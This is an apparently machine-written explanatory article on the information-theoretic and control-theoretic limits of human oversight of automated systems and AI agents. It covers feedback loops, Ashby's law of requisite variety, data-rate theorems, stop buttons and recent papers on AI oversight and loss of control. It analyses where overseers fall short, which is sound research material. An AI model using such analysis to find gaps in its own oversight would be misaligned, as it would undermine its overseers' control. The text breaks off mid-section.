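# When can human overseers keep up with automated systems? Limits from information theory and control theory

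## How is a human overseer described as part of a feedback loop?

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches a machine or program at work and can correct or stop it. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room operators oversee power stations, and software developers oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, reports that this requirement is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

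Whether a person can do this job depends partly on training and attention, which psychologists study, and partly on limits that can be calculated. Feedback control theory deals with systems whose behaviour someone or something observes and corrects, and information theory deals with how much one quantity can reveal about another. Both can treat the overseer as a component with a limited information rate in bits per second, a delay before a correction takes effect, and a maximum number of cases that one person can handle.

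### The loop and its errors

A chemical reaction gives off heat in a tank, and an automatic controller regulates the cooling water and is meant to hold the tank at 80 °C. An operator watches a temperature display and can open an extra cooling valve by hand. The tank and its controller together are the supervised system (engineers say "plant"), the display supplies the observation, the operator is the overseer, and the turn of the valve is the correction. The correction cools the tank, the display shows the new temperature, and the operator responds to it. This is a feedback loop, or closed loop, because the operator sees the effect of the correction and uses it to decide what to do next. A toaster that heats for two minutes regardless of the bread's colour is an open loop.

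In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) model oversight of AI as a similar control loop, in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against a goal, decide, and intervene. The intervention changes the system, so the overseers gather new information and repeat the cycle. In their medical example, a radiologist spots a false finding in an AI-generated report, judges it a danger to the patient, and overrides it.

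Suppose the tank's automatic controller sticks. A warmer mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, so a small temperature error grows. If an uncorrected error doubles every ten minutes, a mixture that is one degree too warm at noon is two degrees too warm at 12:10, four at 12:20 and sixteen at 12:40. The growth rate g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in seconds, here 0.693/600, or about 0.00116 per second. An error that starts at e₀ reaches e₀ × exp(g × t) after t seconds.

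Delay is the time from an event until the overseer's correction takes effect. It includes noticing, deciding, reaching the valve and waiting for the cold water to work. The error grows by a factor of 1.4 during a five-minute delay and by a factor of four during a twenty-minute delay.

Loop gain is how strongly the loop reacts to a given error. Let the operator read the display every ten minutes and add enough cooling to take off k degrees for each degree of error by the next reading. Left alone the error would double, so the next error is (2 − k) times the present one. With k = 0.5 an error of 1 degree goes to 1.5 and then 2.25, because the operator is too timid. With k = 1.5 it shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. With k = 3.5 it goes to −1.5, then +2.25, then −3.4: the operator overcorrects, and the swings get larger each time. Only values of k between 1 and 3 bring the error back towards zero.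 (Delay makes this worse. If the operator reacts only to a reading that is already ten minutes old, no constant k works.)

Stability means that errors stay bounded instead of growing without limit. This is a modest requirement, because an error that stays within 30 degrees is bounded but may still ruin the batch. The growth rate of errors matters most where mistakes cause further mistakes. In many supervised systems, errors do not grow at all. If a printer steadily spoils one label in a hundred, an overseer who is an hour late loses only the labels spoiled in that hour.

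### Counting what passes round the loop

An operator must know about an error to correct it, and information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure how uncertain the operator is. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. If the outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits because its result is easier to guess. An alarm that is on 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.081 bits.

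Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a colleague in the next room tosses a fair coin and calls out the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the call, the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. After the call, it is 0.469 bits, the same as for a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time. So the call conveys 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the coin.

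Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with as few errors as desired. If the colleague can call once a second, the capacity is 0.531 bits per second. Passing on 1,000 tosses almost without error takes at least about 1,880 calls under any scheme, and getting close to that minimum requires spreading repetition over long messages.

Overseers rarely see the raw signal. They see dashboards, alerts and summaries. Summarising a signal cannot add information about its source, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I stands for mutual information. For example, four fair coins carry 4 bits. Someone who learns only the number of heads gets 2.03 bits, and no later analysis of that number will recover which coins landed heads. The operator's thinking is another stage of processing, so the turn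 of the valve cannot contain more information about the tank than the display gave. A better chart of one thermometer's readings therefore can't add information about the tank, though a second thermometer can.

A summary can still be useful. If the operator has time to take in only two bits, the number of heads may be the two bits that the decision needs. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, recommend giving a supervisor all the information appropriate to a particular decision and no more, in the most understandable form. But whoever designs the summary has to know beforehand which faults to look for.

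In control engineering, "bandwidth" means the range of frequencies, or speeds of change, that a loop can follow or suppress, measured in hertz. In computing, it usually means an information rate, in bits per second. For a channel with random (Gaussian) noise, a formula connects the two: capacity = B × log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the frequency range and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with a range of 4,000 hertz carries up to about 26,600 bits per second when the signal is a hundred times as strong as the noise, and 4,000 when the two are equal. A monthly audit may give a human overseer megabytes of data, but an overseer who makes corrections only once a month cannot suppress a fault that comes and goes within an afternoon.

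### Supervisory control

A person who steers a process by hand corrects it more or less continuously. When a computer does the steering, the person's role becomes what Sheridan and Hennessy, who edited a workshop report for the US National Research Council, call supervisory control. In their strict definition, human operators set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a loop through sensors, effectors (the devices that act on the process) and the task environment. The tank works this way when all goes well, with a fast loop through the controller and the cooling water and a slow loop through the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy's broader definition also includes computers that only condense data for display or turn a general command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. The two arrangements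 can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer.

The simplest case in their report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open", which overrides the automatic closing. In general the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it and makes small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience. Feedback from monitoring leads to adjustments within a short time, while what the supervisor learns takes much longer to affect the next plan. The overseer's delay therefore depends on the correction, and any calculation has to specify which one it concerns. The operator of the tank might need five minutes to open a valve and five months to get the faulty controller redesigned.

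Sheridan and Hennessy did not expect the mathematics to fit such systems exactly. Formal control design requires equations for the process and a numerical measure of good performance, and they thought this precision was impossible in practice. That is a serious problem for designing the best supervisor, but less serious for establishing bounds. Showing that a correction will come too late requires much less than a full model of the tank: the growth rate of the error, the delay, and the size of error that does damage.

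### In, on and over the loop

People who write about AI use prepositions to describe the overseer's position. A person *in* the loop approves each action before it takes effect. A person *on* the loop monitors the system while it acts by itself, and can intervene. A person *over* the loop reviews aggregate results, such as last week's error rate, and changes the system's settings or rules rather than individual actions.

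Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test to distinguish a human "in" the loop from one "on" the loop, based on whether the process would produce an output without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If it would, but the person can prevent or change the output, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch. They point out that a well-known scale of automation crosses this border between two adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. A slow human response therefore holds up the work at level 5 but lets mistakes through at level 6.

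Baum and Laux place the review of aggregates after the individual decision has taken effect, when it can only shape later decisions. The timing depends on when a decision takes effect, so if an office holds back a week's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, the reviewer can still stop each of them. One person may also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the human overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The human can only influence the braking by adjusting the trigger distances and sensitivity in advance.

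*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that approval as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". If a reviewer approves every case, their answers have zero entropy and so carry zero bits about which cases were bad. A reviewer who rejects one case in a hundred passes on at most 0.081 bits per case, which is enough if one case in a hundred is bad and the reviewer picks the right ones. One way to use a reviewer's attention is to require approval only where mistakes would do serious harm. In the public collection of coding-agent loops behind *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), 36% of the loops include human approval, concentrated where an action is destructive or touches live systems, money or the outside world.

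Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a different distinction, between control and oversight. They define control as action taken before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and concerns detection, repair and incentives. The two overlap, since they also recognize an "active oversight" in which a person monitors in real time, and they note that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some control. Their example of a factory line with a human inspector can count as either, depending on whether the system is defined as the machines alone or as including the inspector.

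The distinction matters because systems differ in when a human can intervene. An engine's fuel injection runs too fast for any human to supervise live, so engineers have to set its limits beforehand. A bank may find a fraudulent payment afterward and still correct the error, because the payment can be reversed. Manheim and Homewood insist that neither approach helps unless someone can detect the failure.

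### Is there a loop at all?

Some researchers think the feedback-loop description is wrong for most AI systems in use. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish two senses of being "in the loop". A friend who keeps you in the loop gives you information, normally without expecting you to act. In a control loop, as in the robots Sheridan studied, information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back to actuators. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision systems lack this return path, because information comes in from many places and nobody expects the outcome to go back to them. They think the phrase "human in the loop" mostly makes such systems seem safe. They accept one case as a real loop, in which people's feedback trains a learning system, but they consider such systems far from consequential use and not designed for oversight.

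In many cases, a human overseer is not part of a feedback loop. For example, a bank clerk who confirms or overturns a program's loan decisions handles each file once and never finds out which borrowers repaid. Nobody will ever know whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. A stability calculation would be meaningless here because there is no loop to analyze.

But the claim is too broad if it covers every decision system. A loop requires that what the overseer sees depends on the state of the system, that the overseer's actions change how the system behaves later, and that this change shows up in what the overseer sees next. It does not require outcomes to return to every source of data. For the overseer to succeed, the loop must also complete while a correction still matters. Some decision systems do form a loop, even if a slow one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of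 Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) works through a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent searches chats for bomb threats. Human controllers sample both flagged and unflagged messages, compare the flags with what they know from other sources, and then retrain the agent or rewrite its instructions.

AI agents resemble the tank even more closely, because they act step by step and each result feeds into the next step. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats them as closed loops in discrete time and defines "control lag" as the number of steps between when an anomaly is detected and when a corrective signal arrives. The theory is still new, and *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) models such agents with control equations but leaves more complete stability guarantees to future work.

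*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes continuous real-time control from decisions about separate cases. It places predictive maintenance between the two, since software monitors the machinery continuously but the plant operator handles each warning as a separate case.

Without a return path, the results about growth rates and stability do not apply, but the other limits do. The bank clerk is still a channel with limited capacity and cannot identify bad decisions using information that the file does not contain. Reviewing four hundred files at one minute each still takes six hours and forty minutes.

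## How varied must an overseer's responses be?

The tank operator and the bank clerk each have a short list of possible responses. The operator can open the valve or leave it shut, and the clerk can confirm the decision or overturn it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how long such a list has to be. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states or responses, often counted in bits, and proved a limit that he called the law of requisite variety. Several recent papers on AI oversight rely on this law, but some of them omit a condition that the proof requires.

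### Counting responses

Suppose the liquid flowing into the tank varies, so that if the operator did nothing, the mixture would end up at 70, 80 or 90 °C. The operator knows which of these temperatures to expect and has three buttons.

| Temperature if left alone | Heat by 10° | Do nothing | Cool by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 80 °C | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 90 °C | 100 | 90 | 80 |

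Every row contains an 80, so the operator can always reach the target. If the heating button breaks, the first row has only 70 and 60 left, and the operator's choices across the three rows will produce at least two different temperatures. If only one button works, the three rows will produce three different temperatures, whichever button it is.

Ashby presents this as a game. A player D (for disturbance) picks a row, and a player R (for regulator, here the overseer) sees the row and picks a column. He considers only tables in which no column repeats an outcome, so R must use a different column for each row to keep getting the same outcome. With c columns, R can get the same outcome in at most c rows, so a table with r rows leaves at least r/c different outcomes. Nine disturbances and three responses therefore leave at least three outcomes, and often more. In the nine-by-three table that Ashby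 prints, even the best play leaves five.

In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction: V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses. With nine disturbances and three responses, the outcome variety is at least 3.17 − 1.58, or about 1.58 bits. Variety measures how many different outcomes occur, not how good they are, so an overseer who ends up with the same disaster every time has an outcome variety of zero.

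### The same law in bits

Real disturbances are rarely all equally likely, and an overseer may misread them. Ashby therefore proved the law for entropies as well. His condition on the columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), where E is the outcome: for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The rest takes one line, because knowing R can't increase the average uncertainty about E:

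H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R)

So the overseer can absorb at most I(D;R), the mutual information between the disturbance and the response. This is never more than H(R), the entropy of the responses, and it equals H(R) only if each disturbance determines the response. For example, the responses of an operator who presses the three buttons at random have an entropy of 1.58 bits, but the operator absorbs nothing because the responses don't depend on the disturbance.

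Ashby uses two water baths to explain why the entropy of the outcome can measure success. A buyer tests both for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record doesn't show what disturbed it.

This proof assumes that the overseer, R, knows the disturbance before choosing a response. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, point out that nobody can build such a perfect regulator, because it would have to counter each disturbance as it happens. A real thermostat responds only after the water has cooled. They compare the perfect regulator to the frictionless surfaces of physics lessons. The lower limit on failure still applies to real overseers, since one who learns of the disturbance late or imperfectly cannot do better than R.

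### The ship and the general

One of Ashby's exercises applies well to human overseers. A ship's telegraph, which passes orders from the bridge to the engine room, can signal one of nine speeds at most once every five seconds, or log₂ 9 / 5 ≈ 0.63 bits per second. The wheel can take one of fifty positions each second, or about 5.6 bits per second. Experience shows that these controls are normally enough, so Ashby asks readers to infer a limit on the gusts, traffic, shoals and other disturbances that threaten the ship. That limit is normally the sum of the two rates, about 6.3 bits per second. It can only cover disturbances that need a response from the bridge, because the sea moves in far more ways than that and the hull absorbs most of them without anyone touching the wheel.

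The general is worse off. He faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. He has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits per letter. Together they send 10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what he would need. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

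Complete regulation is therefore impossible for this general. Generals have still won battles, because they don't have to respond to every movement of every enemy company, and their officers respond to many of them without consulting them. Ashby also applied the law to Hitler, whose power to regulate Germany was, by this reasoning, "just 1 man-power". He added that this claim would have to be tested in the future.

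### What looking is worth

Ashby's overseer knows what is about to happen. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, start instead from a system that is already in an uncertain state, and ask how far a controller can reduce that uncertainty. They compare closed-loop control with open-loop control, for which their examples are a throttle and a hand brake. Their bound is

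ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open,max + I(X;C)

Here X is the state before the action and C is the controller's choice. The left side is the entropy a controller removes with feedback. The first term on the right is the most entropy any action could remove without observing the state, and the second is the information the controller gathered about the state. Feedback can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy for each bit of information the controller gathered.

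Their example is a single bit, which can be pictured as a coin on a table. The controller may turn the coin over or leave it. If the controller doesn't look, neither action reduces the 1 bit of uncertainty. A controller who looks can turn every tail into a head, using 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of uncertainty. If the controller instead relies on the colleague who gets one toss in ten wrong, each call conveys 0.531 bits. The coin then ends up heads nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the controller has removed 0.531 bits, the same amount the call conveyed.

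The limit depends on the blind term as well as the mutual information, but *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) summarises it as set by the mutual information alone. That summary is correct for the coin but not for a hand brake. If a car may be rolling at any of 64 equally likely speeds, its speed has 6 bits of uncertainty, and the brake removes all of them without anyone reading the speedometer. Touchette and Lloyd call such an action many-to-one because it takes many starting states to the same end state.

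Ashby had made the same allowance. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, his law weakens to V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R. In one of his tables, with five disturbances and four responses, a single response gives the desired result against four of the five disturbances. If the fifth never occurs, R can use that response every time without observing the disturbance.

Another weakness of entropy as a measure of danger is that it doesn't reflect severity, so a tank one degree too warm and a burst tank count only as two different outcomes. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions, which can give large errors more weight than small ones.

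### Does a good overseer need a model?

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) quote it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and take it to mean that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it acts on. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) take it to mean that an oversight system must contain a model of the AI agents it regulates. They conclude that supervisors should work from structured descriptions of what the agents intend and how far they have deviated, rather than from raw logs.

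The theorem proves only that, among the regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome, the simplest always give the same response to the same state of the system. The "model" is just this mapping from states to responses. The theorem holds because if a regulator sometimes gave two responses to the same state, and they led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome was already more common.

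In this sense the rule "heat at 70, do nothing at 80, cool at 90" is a model of the tank. An operator could follow it from a card on the wall without knowing any chemistry. In the theorem, the response can also depend directly on the state. An operator who has to infer the state from old and partial readings may well need to understand the tank, but showing that requires a different argument. The advice about raw logs may be good design, but it doesn't follow from the theorem either.

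### Does unaided oversight "fail mathematically"?

*The CASE Framework* is a scheme for governing AI agents in companies, and it makes the boldest use of Ashby's law. Telukunta and colleagues argue that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety is fixed. Unaided human oversight therefore "fails mathematically, not managerially". They express the requirement as

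H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that needs regulating and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. But the right side is the mutual information between A and O, which never exceeds H(O). The inequality holds for every possible overseer, including one who is asleep, for whom both sides are zero. It can't show that any kind of oversight fails. In Ashby's law the mutual information appears in a different place, as the amount to subtract from the entropy of the disturbances.

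Telukunta and colleagues give a second condition, V_human × G ≥ V_agents, where G is an amplification factor for automated triage, summaries, tiered escalation and other aids. They want it to hold at peak agent variety, not on average, and would block any deployment that doesn't meet it. They warn that the easier a company makes it to deploy new agents, the faster G has to rise.

This condition can fail, but whether it does depends on what V counts. Suppose the overseer has 5 bits of variety and the agents have 20. If V is in bits, G has to be 4. If V is a number of distinguishable states, the overseer has 32 and the agents have about a million, so G has to be 32,768. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, but the number of bits grows only in proportion to it. A hundred agents with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 332 bits, and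 two hundred agents have twice as many bits. Ashby's law rules out any direct magnification of a regulator's capacity, but he agreed that amplification was possible in a sense, because a regulator can get help from other sources.

A company can also reduce the variety the overseer faces. Adams and colleagues work through an example of Ashby's with ten settings, each of which can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. There are about a million combinations, or 20 bits. If neighbouring settings may differ by no more than one, only 21,892 combinations remain, or 14.4 bits. Restricting an agent's tools works the same way, because it removes cases that someone would otherwise have to tell apart.

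*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to AI agents that act as regulators. It states that complete control requires V(R) ≥ V(E), but doesn't mention Ashby's condition on repeated outcomes. Read literally, this would rule out the household fuse, which has only two states but protects wiring from an overcurrent of any size. The paper usefully distinguishes the responses an agent can produce from the situations it can tell apart, and argues that the smaller number sets the limit. Likewise, a human operator with forty buttons whose only display is a green or red lamp can tell only two situations apart, so most of the buttons don't improve control.

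Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. In their view, Ashby's law concerns effective variety. A heater configured never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety, and a reviewer who approves every case has an effective variety of zero, even if other responses are available. Intrinsic variety also depends on timing, since a thermostat that measures the room once a year can't hold the temperature, however powerful the heater. Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which rules that keep subordinates in line with their organisation's goals usually limit how they can react, as when an operator needs a manager's consent to stop a production line.

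### One button for many faults

An overseer needs to respond only to the variety in a system's behaviour that would push the outcome beyond acceptable limits. Ashby's own examples count against a strong reading of his law, on which an overseer needs a separate response for everything the system might do. A tortoise's shell protects it from both bites and blows, so the tortoise doesn't have to tell them apart, while a fencer without armour has to read every thrust. The outcome can also vary within acceptable limits, as in Ashby's water bath, whose temperature may drift between 36 and 37 °C.

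A stop button lets an overseer handle many kinds of fault with one response. Suppose an AI agent can go wrong in a million ways, and halting it leads to the same harmless result in all of them. The overseer then only needs to know whether to press the button. If 1% of runs go wrong, perfect decisions about stopping carry an average of 0.081 bits of information per run, whether there is one kind of fault or a million.

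That figure measures the decision, not the work of reaching it, which may include reading forty pages of logs. Real overseers also make mistakes, and one who stops 80% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones conveys only 0.027 bits per run. In a thousand runs, ten of them bad, this overseer would stop eight of the bad runs and about fifty of the good ones.

Pressing the button must also bring the system to a safe state. Telukunta and colleagues require that the interventions available for each individual agent, including termination, be able to return it to a safe region from any state it can reach. If a system meets that requirement and a person can tell in time when to intervene, the size of the agents' repertoire does not prove that unaided oversight fails.

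Many systems don't meet this condition. Switching off an aircraft's engines in flight is not a safe response to a faulty autopilot. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the records in any of thousands of half-finished arrangements, each of which needs its own repair. In Ashby's terms, the "stop" column no longer repeats its outcomes, so the original law applies again. The button is also useless once the harm is done, for example after an irreversible payment has gone out.

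Stopping a system can itself be a bad outcome. An operator who shuts down a power station at every fault protects the turbines but cuts off the town's electricity. Engineers then have to find the right repair, and identifying one fault among a million equally likely ones still takes about 20 bits of information. But if the town can wait, they may have an afternoon to do this instead of a second.

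## How many bits per second does it take to keep an unstable system in bounds?

Finding one fault among a million takes about 20 bits of information, however long the search takes. If the fault causes an error that grows during the search, the bits must also arrive fast enough, because the growth keeps adding to the uncertainty about the system's state. The data-rate theorem gives the lowest information rate at which a feedback loop can keep such an error bounded. For an error that keeps doubling, the loop needs slightly more than one bit per doubling.

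### Stretching and cutting an interval

Let x be the error in the tank's temperature, and suppose it multiplies by a at every step. The operator adds a correction u, and small disturbances w keep arriving:

x(next) = a·x + u + w

The magnitude of a is greater than 1, so the system is unstable. At each step, the operator receives an R-bit message, which can take 2^R possible values.

We can leave out the disturbances for now. If the operator knows only that the error lies between −8 and +8 degrees, the interval is 16 degrees wide. With a = 2, it is 32 degrees wide one step later. Opening the valve adds cooling that shifts both ends of the interval by the same amount, so only a message can narrow it. The best message of R bits cuts the interval into 2^R equal parts and identifies the part that contains the error. One bit cuts 32 degrees back to 16, so the operator makes no progress. Two bits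 cut it to 8 degrees. In the next step, the interval doubles to 16 degrees and two more bits cut it to 4.

In general a width L becomes |a| × L / 2^R after one step. It shrinks only if 2^R exceeds |a|, or equivalently

R > log₂|a|

A better code can't get around this limit. After n steps the operator has received one of at most 2^(nR) sequences of messages. If the starting errors cover a length L, at least one sequence must correspond to a group of errors covering a length of L / 2^(nR) or more. The operator makes the same corrections for every error in that group, so the corrections shift the group without shrinking it, while the system stretches it by a factor of |a|^n. The group ends up covering a length of at least L × (|a|/2^R)^n. If R is below log₂|a|, that length grows without limit, so no series of corrections can keep every error in the group small.

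In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, Nair and Evans (2005) studied the data rate below which no coding or control law can stabilise a system, and extended the result to linear systems with random noise. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter used information theory to derive the same quantity as the rate at which an unstable system produces information.

Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example in which the error is multiplied by 1.5 at each step, and a disturbance then adds or subtracts up to 0.5. The minimum rate is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits per step. The controller gets 1 bit per step, which tells it whether the error is positive. If so, it subtracts 1.5, and otherwise it adds 1.5. An error between 0 and 2 grows to somewhere between −0.5 and 3.5, and the correction brings it back to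 between −2 and 2. The same happens on the negative side, so an error that starts at zero never leaves that range.

The example assumes a firm limit on the disturbances. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption and allows rare disturbances of any size. It shows that the controller then needs ⌊a⌋ + 1 possible messages to choose from at each step, where ⌊a⌋ means a rounded down to a whole number. One yes-or-no answer per step is therefore enough when a is at least 1 but less than 2. When a is exactly 2, the controller needs three possible messages.

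Their scheme mostly checks whether the error is above or below zero, but at fixed times it checks whether the error is still inside the range the controller has assumed. If not, the controller stops correcting and widens the range repeatedly until it contains the error, then resumes correcting. Nair and Evans proved that without some such change of scale, no fixed number of bits per step keeps the average cost bounded. Dividing a fixed range more finely doesn't help, because errors can still fall outside it.

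### One bit per doubling time

In a real tank, the error grows continuously. If it grows at rate g per second and the operator reads the display every T seconds, it multiplies by exp(g × T) between readings. The minimum is then g × T / 0.693 bits per reading. Dividing by T gives g / 0.693 bits per second, which is one bit per doubling time, however often the operator reads the display. If the error doubles every ten minutes, the operator needs about 0.0017 bits per second.

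*Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) derives a lower bound of this kind directly in continuous time, for a system with no disturbances and instant communication. Unknown disturbances or slow communication can only raise the number of bits required. Requiring the uncertainty to shrink, rather than just stop growing, also raises it. Halving the uncertainty every ten minutes takes two bits per ten minutes, one to cancel the growth and one for the halving.

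Some measurements of human performance suggest that an overseer can supply roughly 10 bits per second. By this theorem, that rate would be enough to keep up with a single variable that doubles every 0.1 seconds. This is unrealistic in practice, because a person who takes a quarter of a second to react would let each error grow almost sixfold before responding, and delay imposes separate limits.

### Counting modes, not variables

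Most systems have many variables that affect each other. In a linear system, engineers can usually separate them into modes, which are combinations of variables that each grow or shrink by a factor of their own. The data-rate theorem then adds up the unstable ones:

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, over all modes with |λᵢ| of at least 1

where λᵢ is the growth factor of mode i per step.

Two tanks stand side by side and exchange heat. The error in their average temperature doubles every ten minutes, while the difference between their temperatures halves in the same time. There are two thermometers but only one unstable mode, the average, so the minimum is still one bit per ten minutes. The stable mode doesn't lower that minimum. The area of uncertainty stays constant, since it doubles in one direction and halves in the other, but the error in the average keeps growing if nobody corrects it.

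Ten thousand independent variables that each double every minute need 10,000 / 60, or about 167 bits per second. If each overseer can supply 10 bits per second, that would take 17 overseers with no overlap in their work and no wasted attention. One overseer could handle at most 600 of the variables. If a single fault drives all ten thousand together, however, they form one unstable mode and need only one bit per minute in total. The required rate depends on how many of the errors grow independently, so the number of dials on a control panel is a poor guide on its own.

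### Why channel capacity is not enough

So far, we have assumed that every message arrives intact. Over a noisy channel, a Shannon capacity above log₂|a| is not always enough to keep the system in bounds, as Sahai and Mitter show with a counterexample.

Their channel carries a number of unlimited precision at each step, so its capacity is infinite, but half the time the number gets lost and the controller knows it. The error again multiplies by 1.5 per step. Whenever a number gets through, the controller cancels the whole error, and only the newest disturbance remains. During a run of losses, the error keeps growing. At any moment there is about one chance in a thousand that the last ten numbers all got lost. A disturbance from ten steps back has by then grown 58-fold, and its square has grown 3,325-fold. Weighted by its probability, such a run contributes 3.2 to the average squared error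 (in units of the original disturbance). A run of twenty losses is a thousand times rarer but contributes 10.5. The contributions keep rising by a factor of 9/8 for each extra loss, so the average squared error grows without limit. The average size of the error stays bounded, because its contributions are multiplied by only 3/4 for each extra loss.

The average that matters depends on how quickly harm grows with the size of the error. If doubling the error quadruples the harm, the expected harm in this example is unbounded.

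The problem is how slowly the controller becomes certain about the past. A mistake left uncorrected for d steps grows by a factor of |a|^d, so the probability that it is still uncorrected must fall faster than the mistake grows. Sahai and Mitter capture this requirement with a measure called anytime capacity. In their set-up, the receiver keeps revising its estimates of all earlier messages. The channel achieves "anytime reliability" α if the probability that any message at least d steps old is still wrong is at most K × 2^(−αd), for some constant K and every d. The anytime capacity at α is the highest rate at which this is possible. If the sender can see what the receiver received, keeping the average of |x|^η bounded requires an anytime capacity of at least log₂|a| at reliability α = η × log₂|a|. When η = 2, this average is the mean squared error.

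An overseer's lapses fit this model fairly well. Suppose an error doubles between checks, and the overseer reads the display perfectly but misses one check in three at random. Each missed check quadruples the squared error, while the chance of a run of misses falls only threefold with each additional miss. The average squared error therefore grows without limit, though the average error does not. To keep the average squared error bounded, the overseer would have to miss fewer than one check in four. Real lapses are worse than random ones, because people who fall asleep or leave the room miss many checks in a row.

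An auditor who only monitors a system can do well with a channel that would be too unreliable for the operator controlling it. Sahai and Mitter imagine a second observer who only estimates the state of a system that somebody else has already stabilised. With the same channel that loses half the numbers, this observer's average squared error stays bounded, because a wrong estimate has no effect on the next state. A test in which people merely report what a well-behaved system is doing is therefore weak evidence that they could control it.

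Yüksel (2012), in *Characterization of Information Channels for Asymptotic Mean Stationarity and Stochastic Stability*, shows that for memoryless channels an ordinary capacity above log₂|a| is enough for a weaker goal, which is that the long-run statistics of the error settle down. Rare errors may then be of any size. Guaranteeing that the error never passes some fixed limit requires enough zero-error capacity, the rate at which a channel can carry messages with no mistakes at all. The channel that loses numbers has a zero-error capacity of zero, because a long run of losses is always possible. An overseer who has some chance of missing any given check also has a zero-error capacity of zero, so no procedure can give such an overseer that guarantee while the system is unstable and disturbances keep arriving.

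Reports often reach an overseer through a chain of other people or programs. *Stabilization of Linear Systems Over Gaussian Networks* (Zaidi, Oechtering and colleagues, 2013) calculates what a chain of noisy radio relays can do when only one of them transmits at a time. Suppose the sensor's signal has 15 times the power of the noise on each link, and the relays share the same total power among them. A direct link then supports up to 2 bits per step, while three relays support at most 0.55 bits and ten support at most 0.19. If the power is fixed, the limit goes to zero as the chain gets longer. Part of that loss comes from taking turns, so an office where everyone works at once would do better than these figures.

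### When the correction is unreliable

An operator who sees the tank perfectly may still have a bad valve. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, study this case, in which the uncertainty lies in the effect of the action. Their system follows

x(next) = a × (x + B·u)

where B is a random factor, drawn afresh at each step, that determines how much of the correction takes effect.

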